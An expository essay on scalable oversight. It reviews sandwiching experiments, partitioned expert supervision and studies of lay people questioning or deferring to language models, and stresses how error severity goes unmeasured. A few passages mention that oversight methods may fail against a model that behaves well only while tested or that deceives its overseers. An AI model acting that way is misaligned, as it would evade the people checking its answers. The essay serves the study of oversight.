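The true figure depends mostly on how long each rating takes. The next table uses $50 an hour, roughly what the ImageNet biologists earned, and an assumed $150 for specialists who are harder to recruit.

| Time per rating | Total hours | At $50 an hour | At $150 an hour |
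|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 100 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 5 minutes | 1,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| 1 hour | 12,000 | $600,000 | $1.8 million |

None of these estimates includes recruiting the experts, writing their instructions or settling their disagreements. The first two rows might suit short questions, such as whether a patient needs a particular blood test, but checking a typical HLE answer belongs in the last row.

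A group with less money could have one expert rate all 4,000 items and two more rate a random 400. That takes 4,800 ratings, or $48,000 at $10 each. The overlap would show how often experts disagree, but on the other 3,600 items nobody could outvote a mistaken rater.

### Asking specialists only what they can rule out

Sometimes no single specialist knows the answer, however much the evaluator pays. A patient's chest pain might come from the heart, the lungs, the stomach or the nerves, and a cardiologist may only be able to rule out the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial judgements.

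The method needs multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to a different specialist's field. For each question, the evaluator picks one specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer is in that person's field. If the specialist says yes, the evaluator knows the correct answer; otherwise, the evaluator can rule out only that specialist's option and check whether the model chose it.

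A correct model answer never matches a ruled-out option. With $K$ options, a wrong answer matches it with probability $1/(K-1)$, because the specialist was chosen at random and the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. If $q$ is the share of "no" questions on which the model avoided the ruled-out option, its estimated accuracy is

$$\hat{A} = 1-(K-1)(1-q).$$

Suppose there are four options and 300 "no" answers, and the model chose the ruled-out option 30 times. Each of those 30 choices represents about three wrong answers, so the model was wrong about 90 times and its estimated accuracy is 70%. Nobody had to know the correct diagnosis for any of the 300 patients to make this estimate.

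The main cost of the method is precision. To match the precision of $n$ full answers, an evaluator needs

$$n\left(1+\frac{K-2}{A}\right)$$

"no" answers, where $A$ is the model's true accuracy. In the example above, the method needs nearly four times as many, so if a full answer costs $10, it saves money only when a "no" costs less than about $2.60. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, it needs 71 times as many.

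Yin and colleagues came close to that second situation when they had a model sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. The "no" answers alone gave an estimated accuracy of 11%, with a standard deviation of 16 points, too imprecise to be useful. They work better as a supplement to full answers. On American medical licensing questions, adding 900 "no" answers to 300 full ones cut the standard deviation from about 1.5 points to 1.1.

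The researchers generated all these "no" answers from existing answer keys, without asking any specialists. Real specialists would make mistakes, hesitate, and disagree about the boundaries between fields. If they wrongly ruled out 5% of the cases in their field, a perfect model's estimated accuracy would be about 95%, much as it would be if 5% of the keys were wrong. There is some reason to think specialists could do this well, since the chemist who sorted questions by his own research area was right on 94% of those inside it. But he was choosing among answers within his field, which is a different task from recognising that a case lies outside it.

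The method could not have repaired HLE, because only 24% of HLE's questions are multiple-choice and their options seldom correspond to separate specialties. The method also can't supply a severity score, because it estimates how many answers are wrong without identifying most of them. When a model attributes a patient's symptoms to the heart and a cardiologist rules that out, the evaluator learns only that the model was wrong. The potential harm depends on whether the patient had heartburn or a collapsed lung, which the cardiologist's answer doesn't establish.

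## The 2022 sandwiching experiment: lay people question a model that knows more

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam could hire people who understood the questions. If an AI system ever knows more than every specialist, nobody will be able to check its answers that way. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to practise for that situation while experts can still check the results.

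Cotra's main example was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. Its training text contained more medical research than any doctor could read, along with a lot of nonsense, and by default it imitated whatever sort of web page the prompt resembled. Somebody without medical training would need a way to get its best advice and a way to tell whether they had succeeded.

Sandwiching needs a task on which a model does better than lay people but worse than experts. The lay people try to get expert-quality work out of the model by questioning it or training it on their feedback. For example, people who can't program might try to get good code, or people who speak only English might try to get a good French translation. The experts take no part until the end, when they judge the result. The lay people also can't use anything experts have written, so a team working on medical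 advice may not open a medical textbook.

People overseeing a model that surpasses every expert would be in the lay group's position, with a capable but unreliable model and nobody to ask. In the sandwiching experiment, though, experts find the mistakes before anybody acts on them. Cotra expected that a method that lets lay people match experts in several fields would probably keep working once the model became slightly better than the experts. This is plausible for small improvements in the model, but less so if the model behaves well only while people are testing it. Cotra acknowledged that the suggested projects weren't designed to expose such a model.

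### Ten people, two tests and a chat window

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified sandwiching experiment run at the AI company Anthropic. "Scalable oversight" means supervision that still works when a model knows more than its supervisors. The experiment used two existing sets of four-option multiple-choice questions.

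MMLU consists largely of practice questions for high-school to professional exams, and many require specialist knowledge. QuALITY tests comprehension of a story of about 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes, so they could not finish it. They lacked time rather than training, so an "expert" here is anyone who has read the whole story.

The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited five people for each task and paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. At $20 an hour, a five-minute reading question costs about $1.67 in wages, much less than paying a physician to grade a chatbot answer.

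The participants talked to a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. The assistant received the story for the reading task, but it did not automatically receive the question in either task, so participants had to decide what to ask. They could restart the conversation at any time, which cleared the assistant's memory but left its earlier replies on their screen. Restarting was useful because the assistant tended to stick to a mistake once it had made one. Participants then chose an option and stated their confidence on a five-step scale from 25% (a pure guess) to 100%.

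One transcript concerns a land deed that limits future buyers to single-family houses on plots of at least two acres. The participant had to say whether this was an easement, an affirmative covenant, a covenant for quiet enjoyment or a negative covenant. The assistant first called it a "restrictive covenant", which wasn't an option. The participant restarted, asked for definitions of the options one at a time, and asked which of them fitted a limit on plot size. The assistant answered "negative covenant". The participant then restarted again, asked the whole question and got the same answer, which was correct.

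### What the experiment left out

Participants could question the model but not retrain it. Bowman and colleagues argue that success under this restriction is nearly as good as success when retraining is allowed, because people who can reliably get correct answers could later use them as training data. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the answers being reliable.

The researchers scored the answers against the two tests' own answer keys, and no experts took part who could dispute a key or judge one mistake to be worse than another. Pilot runs had revealed recurring formatting errors in MMLU, and its maintainers fixed the most systematic ones before the experiment.

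The researchers also showed participants the correct answer after each question to encourage them to try different approaches. People overseeing a superhuman model would never get this feedback, but it doesn't seem to have taught participants much, since their accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first half of the questions and the second.

### People and model together

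| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, vote of four | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, vote of four | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, estimates from earlier work | 90.0% | 93.5% |

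On both tasks, the average participant with the model beat the model's best result alone by about 10 percentage points, and beat the average participant without it by much more. Participants answered only 100 questions in each condition, and the questions differed with and without the model, so each figure could easily be off by several points. The gain is unlikely to be luck, because the results were similar on two quite different tasks.

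The last row is less reliable because the study didn't test experts. The 90% for exam questions is what the test's creators estimated a committee of experts would score, and the 93.5% comes from people who read the stories without a time limit.

The exam questions also barely meet the requirement that the model know more than the lay people. With a simple prompt, the model was exactly as accurate as they were, and with the best prompting method it only matched the accuracy of their combined vote. The people and the model seem to have had about the same amount of knowledge, but about different things.

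The researchers left one participant per task out of these results because they had done too well without help. One scored 84% on the exam questions, where the remaining four averaged 57%, and the other scored 89% on the reading questions, where the rest averaged 49%. Bowman and colleagues couldn't fully rule out cheating, but thought the first was exceptionally good at trivia and the second at speed-reading. Leaving them out makes sense because sandwiching needs people who lack something the model can supply, but it also makes it harder to see cases where the model is no help. Each of the two, working alone, outscored the combined vote of the four people who had the model, though on a different sample of questions. An evaluator who recruits "lay people" may therefore get a group with very mixed abilities.

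### Confident mistakes

The vote in the table gives more weight to confident people. The researchers assign each participant's stated confidence to the chosen option, divide the remainder equally among the other three, and multiply the four participants' probabilities for each option. Suppose three people choose B with 60% confidence and one chooses C with the maximum, which counts as 99%. The scores are

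$$B: 0.6^3 \times 0.0033 \approx 0.0007, \qquad C: 0.133^3 \times 0.99 \approx 0.0023,$$

so C wins against three votes for B. This is helpful if the fourth person really knows the answer, but not if the assistant has talked them into it.

Access to the model raised average confidence from 54% to 80% on the exam questions and from 38% to 75% on the reading questions. Much of this increase was justified, since accuracy rose too. But on 84 of the exam questions the vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, and it was right on only 81% of those, so about 16 of the 22 wrong votes had maximum confidence. An overseer who sent an expert only the questions below 99% would have sent 16 questions and found about 6 of the 22 errors.

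Another transcript shows how such a mistake can arise. The question was which style of leadership had produced the most work in a 1939 psychology experiment. The participant presented each option to the assistant as a true-or-false statement in a new conversation, a method others had recommended. The assistant rejected "authoritarian" and favoured democratic or participative leadership in every conversation. The participant chose "democratic", but the answer in the key is "authoritarian".

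Restarting the conversation exposes an error only if the assistant's answers vary. If training has left the assistant with a consistent error, three fresh conversations will produce the same wrong answer, which looks like independent confirmation. ChemCrow's grader, a second copy of GPT-4, had a similar weakness. Bowman and colleagues say their results are not strong enough to justify using this method where the stakes are high.

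### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues drew on participants' notes to describe how they had cross-examined the assistant, and it would be natural to credit the gain to this questioning. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations, along with a second set of data from a repetition of the experiment. They counted how many messages participants sent before right and wrong answers:

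| Data | Messages before a right answer | Messages before a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, original | 4.52 | 5.60 |
| Exam questions, repetition | 3.61 | 5.80 |
| Timed reading, original | 4.53 | 4.54 |
| Timed reading, repetition | 4.35 | 4.59 |

On the exam questions, longer conversations were associated with fewer correct answers. Each additional message multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.93 in the original data and by 0.85 in the repetition. For someone with a 75% chance of being right, five more messages would correspond to a chance of about 68% in the original data or 57% in the repetition. Participants who restarted the conversation were also right less often. The reading questions showed no significant relationship in either dataset.

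The original result has a p-value of 0.013, which slightly overstates the evidence because the test treats about 400 answers as independent, though they came from four people answering the same 100 questions. The effect was stronger in the repetition, so the pattern is probably real. The pattern doesn't prove that talking to the model did any harm, since people ask more about questions they find difficult.

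Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others. If a person knows a share $k$ of the answers and the model is right on a share $m$ of the rest, the pair's accuracy is

$$k + (1-k)\,m.$$

By a rough calculation, deferring to the model on questions people couldn't answer could account for the whole gain on the exam questions. People alone scored 57.2%. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest with a one-in-four chance of being right, they knew about 43%. Deferring to a model that is right 57.2% of the time on the remaining 57% gives a total of 75.6%, and participants averaged 75.4%. The close match is partly luck. The questions people couldn't answer were probably harder for the model too, in which case deferring would have gained less and the questioning must have contributed something. But the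 score alone isn't evidence that anyone caught a model mistake on a question they couldn't already answer.

The same calculation for the reading questions gives 72%, below the 76.8% that participants achieved. They may have checked some of the assistant's claims, because they asked it for quotations and searched the story to confirm them. That is encouraging for tasks where the overseer can check a source.

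### Why deferring stops working

The strategy improves on the model only where the person knows something the model doesn't, and this advantage shrinks as models improve. It can become a disadvantage, because people are sometimes wrong about things they feel sure of. The table assumes that a person feels sure of 43% of the answers.

| Model alone | Pair, if the person is always right when sure | Pair, if the person is right 95% of the time when sure |
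|---|---|---|
| 57% | 75% | 73% |
| 80% | 89% | 86% |
| 95% | 97% | 95% |
| 99% | 99.4% | 97% |

This person adds 16 to 18 points when working with the 2022 model. If the model is right 99% of the time, the person adds almost nothing at best, and at worst replaces more correct answers than wrong ones. In Recchia and colleagues' own experiments, people with a model did no better than the model alone on questions that lay people could seldom answer unaided.

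A person who defers to the model accepts all of its errors on questions they can't answer, however accurate the model is. An evaluator would want an expert's help with those errors, so the method is least useful for the errors that overseers most need help catching.

### Grave errors count once, like all the others

Bowman and colleagues write that a full programme of sandwiching should end by assessing how often oversight fails and "how harmful its failures are likely to be". Their experiment measures only how often it fails. It scores answers against an answer key and weights every question equally, and nobody judges how severe an error is.

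Suppose a 100-question exam includes 5 questions, such as which drug to withhold from a patient with failing kidneys, where a wrong answer could kill somebody. Two teams each miss 22 questions, so both score 78%. Team A gets the five dangerous questions right, and Team B gets them all wrong. If a dangerous error carried 25 penalty points and any other error 1, Team A would have 22 points and Team B 142.

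There is some reason to fear that real lay teams would resemble Team B, because people who answer what they know and defer on the rest will correct the model about everyday matters but trust it on specialist ones, such as kidneys. This is still a guess, since many specialist errors are harmless and the published scores don't show which questions participants got wrong.

Wrong options also differ in severity, but choosing a drug that does nothing and choosing one that stops the heart both score zero. The multiple-choice format also makes omissions, one kind of grave error, much easier to avoid, because the correct answer is always on the screen. Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, which a reader of ordinary medical advice has to notice without a list of options.

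Accuracy can rise even while people catch fewer of the model's mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items related to AI safety. In one version, a model split each task into parts and filled in most of the answers for people to edit. With this help, the accuracy of three-person panels rose from 62.5% to 64.5% overall but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on items the model got wrong by itself. The comparison is observational, so the help may not have caused all of that drop. If the model's errors included the gravest ones, the panels with this help would have been a worse safeguard despite their higher overall accuracy.

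A sandwiching experiment could measure severity without having experts help the participants. Experts could assign every wrong option to a severity tier beforehand, and the researchers could then report what share of the model's grave errors the participants corrected. This would require many more questions. The 2022 model got about 43 of every 100 exam questions wrong. If a tenth of those errors were grave, 100 questions would yield about four grave errors, and collecting 50 would take nearly 1,200 questions.

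Researchers still use the design, and some have restored the expert evaluator that Bowman and colleagues left out. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), users with little experience of software development guide a model as it writes the requirements for a program, and an expert evaluator takes no part in the writing. The evaluator could judge which faults in the document would ruin the program and which a developer would fix quickly, whereas an answer key only shows whether an option is right or wrong.

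## Later tests of non-expert overseers: deference, research and two-sided arguments

The participants in the 2022 experiment may have done well mainly because they could answer some questions that the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues removed most of that advantage in two experiments by using questions on which most people could do little better than guess. They released the results as a preprint in 2025 and published them at a conference in March 2026. Participants in both experiments knew that the model was usually but not always right.

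### Questioning a model that is right three times in four

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, on surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, a constructed language with very few speakers. The medical and legal questions came from textbooks and exam guides. For Lojban, participants picked the grammatical sentence from a pair, and a computer program supplied the correct answer. Existing answer keys and a program therefore replaced the expert, and every wrong answer counted the same.

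The model was GPT-3.5. The preprint's introduction to this experiment names GPT-4, but its methods section and the conference version both give GPT-3.5. The researchers tested the model on each question beforehand, then gave every participant three questions it had answered correctly and one it had answered incorrectly.

Participants first answered alone, then questioned the model and answered again, spending about seven minutes per question. They couldn't search the web. The researchers taught them the techniques that had seemed to work in 2022, such as restarting the conversation and asking for one fact at a time.

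| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before using the model | 55% |
| Participants afterwards | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 75% |

Participants learned a lot from the model, but they would have scored higher by copying its answers. GPT-3.5 had been wrong on one question per participant, or 192 in all, and participants got 72 of those right. Since their overall accuracy was 71%, they must also have missed about 100 questions that the model had answered correctly.

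Some of the 72 corrections had little to do with oversight. In 20 cases, GPT-3.5 itself supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, the participant entered the wrong option by mistake, learned nothing useful, already knew the answer or looked it up elsewhere. In the other 40, about a fifth of the model's errors, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably also fail against a model good at deceiving people.

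They also had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of asking questions on 72 new problems. Imitating one participant's long conversations raised the model's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%, apparently by giving it more chances to reconsider. Many newer models already reason at length before answering, so people may help them less in this way.

### Arguments for both answers

Half the participants also read two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each option, before questioning it. The researchers hoped this would reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits one's beliefs.

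Participants who read both arguments scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but that gap could easily be due to chance. Those who read both were clearly more accurate on the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but the result fits a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, which found a similar pattern with weak language models as the judges.

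Whether such help is worthwhile depends on how the evaluator weights two kinds of mistake. Suppose the arguments lead people to reject 20 more of every 100 wrong answers, but also 2 more of every 100 right ones. (Recchia and colleagues found no such loss on right answers, but a different task might produce one.) With a model that is right 75% of the time, overall accuracy changes by

$$0.25 \times 20 - 0.75 \times 2 = 3.5 \text{ points}.$$

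If the model is right 95% of the time, accuracy changes by 0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 2, a loss of 0.9 points. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would therefore drop the arguments as the model improved. But the arguments are still worth having if accepting a wrong answer does at least twice as much harm as rejecting a right one.

Other work is more favourable to two-sided arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, 2025) compared debates with advice from a single AI system for people judging claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate improved accuracy by 4 to 10%. It helped people with mainstream beliefs most, by up to 15.2% on the COVID-19 claims. It also moved sceptics who had misjudged the claims towards the accurate view.

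Results of this kind depend on how reliable the single adviser is. Recchia and colleagues point out that in some earlier debate experiments the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so someone who always trusted it would be right only half the time. Always trusting an adviser that chooses its own side and is right 75% of the time is much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which an oversight method had beaten such an adviser.

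### Twenty minutes of research

The second experiment let participants check the model's claims online, whereas those in the first had to rely on the model's statements. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in Britain, who each worked through 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered the same four fields, and domain experts verified the answers. This time the June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote a long answer to each question, and 36 of the 48 were right.

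For each question, participants used a slider to estimate how likely each option was. They estimated again after reading GPT-4's answer, and a final time after about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools. About half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

One item was to choose the Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" from two options that differed by a single word, "klaku" or "krixa". GPT-4 chose "klaku" on the grounds that "krixa" means "scream". It also suggested first checking the exact meanings of both words, which someone with a Lojban dictionary could do.

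The researchers paid $17.50 per question, or about $89,000 for the two main groups before bonuses. They also recruited ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answers.

| | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% | |
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% | 4 points |
| The same, with GPT-4's research questions | 73% | 6 points |
| Online research only (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |

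The research questions made no significant difference overall. Among the first 67 participants, those who received them did slightly worse than those who didn't. That gap disappeared among the remaining 39, who could earn $15 for each correct answer and had more freedom over how long to spend.

The spread of the scores is more informative than the averages. Someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would score 75%, and most people who saw its answers scored within a few questions of that. The scores of the ten people who worked without it varied widely. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main groups, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answers may therefore have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, though ten people are too few to be sure.

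### Growing more confident in wrong answers

On average, the online research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they did learn something from the research.

Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a search finds no problem. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and 20 minutes of research exposes 40% of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Somebody who finds nothing wrong should then raise their confidence from 75% to

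$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.6} \approx 83\%.$$

But for the 40% of wrong answers that the research exposes, confidence should fall to zero. Average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore drop from 75% to about 50%, yet in the experiment it rose. Either participants read too much into finding no objection, or the pages they found misled them. With only 12 wrong answers in the set, a few misleading topics could have had a large effect.

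In the conference version, Recchia and colleagues quote participants' notes that support the first explanation. One participant found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. Another, who struggled to understand a legal question, felt there was "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Experts thought that only 39% of GPT-4's research questions about its 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the share was 55%. Every wrong answer came with at least one useful question, but participants had no good way to tell which it was. Participants who received the questions gained less confidence in GPT-4's right answers than the other group did, but just as much in its wrong ones.

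Overseers can also defer to a model too little. The generalist physicians in the NOHARM study often left out suggestions that specialists considered appropriate.

Recchia and colleagues tested two simple kinds of help with lay judges on two-option questions, and they write that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". They expect that confirmation bias might be weaker with expert judges or better methods. Both models date from 2023. A newer model would probably write better research questions, but it would also make fewer obvious mistakes, so it is unclear whether people would catch a larger share of its errors. As in the first experiment, nobody rated the severity of the errors, and a mistake about surgery counted as much as one about Lojban vocabulary.

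### FindTheFlaws: marking the error itself

An overseer can reject the wrong answer to a two-option question without understanding what is wrong with it. To test for that understanding, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues assembled five datasets of long solutions in which experts had marked the errors (*FindTheFlaws*, 2026).

| Field | Usable material | What the experts recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 222 solutions to exam questions | A description of the error |
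| Graduate-level science | 382 solutions | The first wrong step |
| Mathematics | 190 solutions | The first wrong step |
| Programming | 1,266 arguments about whether a program works | What is wrong with the argument |
| Law, surgery and Lojban | 4,022 sentences from longer answers | A verdict and critique for each sentence |

Some of the errors are genuine model mistakes, and experts or models planted others. The labels record where each error is and what is wrong, but not how serious it is. A sentence with an instruction to cut the wrong artery and one with a slightly inaccurate recovery time would both count as flawed.

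The researchers asked several language models to decide whether each solution or sentence was correct and to explain any error. The table shows the best model's result in each field next to the human experts' result. The verdict scores are F1, with "correct" as the positive class.

| Field | Verdict (F1), best model | Verdict (F1), experts | Errors explained, best model | Errors explained, experts |
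|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

The expert behind the dramatic-looking medical result was a single clinician, who did only moderately better than someone would have by calling all 222 solutions correct, which would have earned an F1 of 0.44. In surgery, where the expert result is a majority vote of three clinicians, people and the best model were about equal. The strongest models tested, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, date from 2025, so current models may well do better.

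On the science problems, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but much worse at identifying the error. An overseer with GPT-4o's abilities could therefore reject bad answers but couldn't judge how serious the errors were, because that depends on what the errors are.

Arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons were harder still. The best model explained the flaw in 40% of them, and human programmers did so in 26%. An evaluator who checked only the final verdicts would count all of these arguments as correct.

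The percentages for explained errors are somewhat uncertain, because another language model judged whether each explanation matched the expert's. Where several experts had described an error in a medical solution, the judging model compared the explanation with only one of their descriptions. A model that noticed a different but real problem could therefore lose credit.

Clinicians could add severity tiers to the 160 flawed medical solutions with fairly little work. But if only a tenth of the errors were severe, a measured detection rate of 80% on those could be off by about 20 points in either direction.

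### People combined with GPT-5 mini

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested assisted overseers with a newer model and a wider range of tasks. The study took 1,886 questions from nine existing tests of knowledge, factual accuracy, long-document reading and the detection of deception. More than 420 people took part, and at least three answered each question. GPT-5 mini answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer counted as its response. The study used the tests' answer keys in place of an expert's judgment and gave every error the same weight.

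On the 952 questions in the main comparison, GPT-5 mini scored 68.9% and the people's majority vote scored 49.9%. Using people's answers on some of the questions where the model was unsure raised accuracy to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the model alone.

People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so there was little to gain from knowing which to trust. Even someone who always knew would have answered only about 78% correctly. The model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions to hand over, since it was similar whether the model was right or wrong.

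Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions on which the model was least confident. One method showed them GPT-5 mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%, a lead of less than one question out of 122. Accuracy improved by 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where they were wrong, so people were mostly adopting good suggestions rather than catching bad ones.

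This is nearly the reverse of Recchia's first experiment, in which reading two arguments helped when the model was wrong. The number of possible answers may explain the difference. When a question has only two, one of the arguments always supports the right answer. When it has more, the model's top two answers may both be wrong, and then neither explanation supports the right one.

The other method split a question into parts and asked people only about the parts on which GPT-5 mini was unsure. The model then assembled the final answer. This improved accuracy by 25 points on reading questions, 18 on Humanity's Last Exam and 10 on factual searches, though each figure comes from 30 questions or fewer. Some of the gain on the exam may be unreliable because its answer key contains errors. The method failed on all three tests of deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the parts concerned a conversation's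 topic rather than whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone.

That failure is unfortunate because people could have helped there. On one of the deception tests, unaided people scored 83% and GPT-5 mini scored 82%.

### Steering a model before it answers

People can also guide a model before it produces something too long for them to check. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* tests this on writing the requirements for a website. The system breaks a request, such as one for a recipe-sharing site, into a tree of small decisions. At each step, the user chooses or ranks a few options, or says they don't know or don't care. The system uses the replies to revise its later questions, then writes the full document.

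In the main test, which covered 37 cases, language models played both the novice and the expert. DeepSeek-R1 acted as a user with a detailed set of wishes, and a version of Qwen3 judged how many of them the finished document met. Models had also written the wishes, based on real websites.

| Model writing the document | No conversation | Free conversation | Guided choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
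| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

Guided choices gave the best result for all three models, but the size of the gain depends on the comparison. The abstract of *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* reports a 54% improvement, which is Gemini's relative gain over free conversation. Gemini did better with no conversation than with free conversation, and guided choices improved on that higher result by about 19%. The same comparison for Claude shows a gain of under 4%.

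Although the researchers checked the simulated user's behaviour against that of real users, it also had an advantage over most real novices because it had a complete description of the website it was supposed to want. Someone planning a first website may not have decided, for example, what should happen when a customer forgets a password.

The score is the share of requirements that the document meets. A missing way to log in therefore lowers the score as much as a layout that doesn't adapt to a phone, although the first could make the site unusable. None of the experiments in this section reports how often overseers caught severe errors compared with mild ones. For this experiment, that would be fairly easy to find out, because the judge already checks the requirements one at a time. An experienced developer could mark the essential ones, and the researchers could then rescore the existing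 documents without running new conversations.
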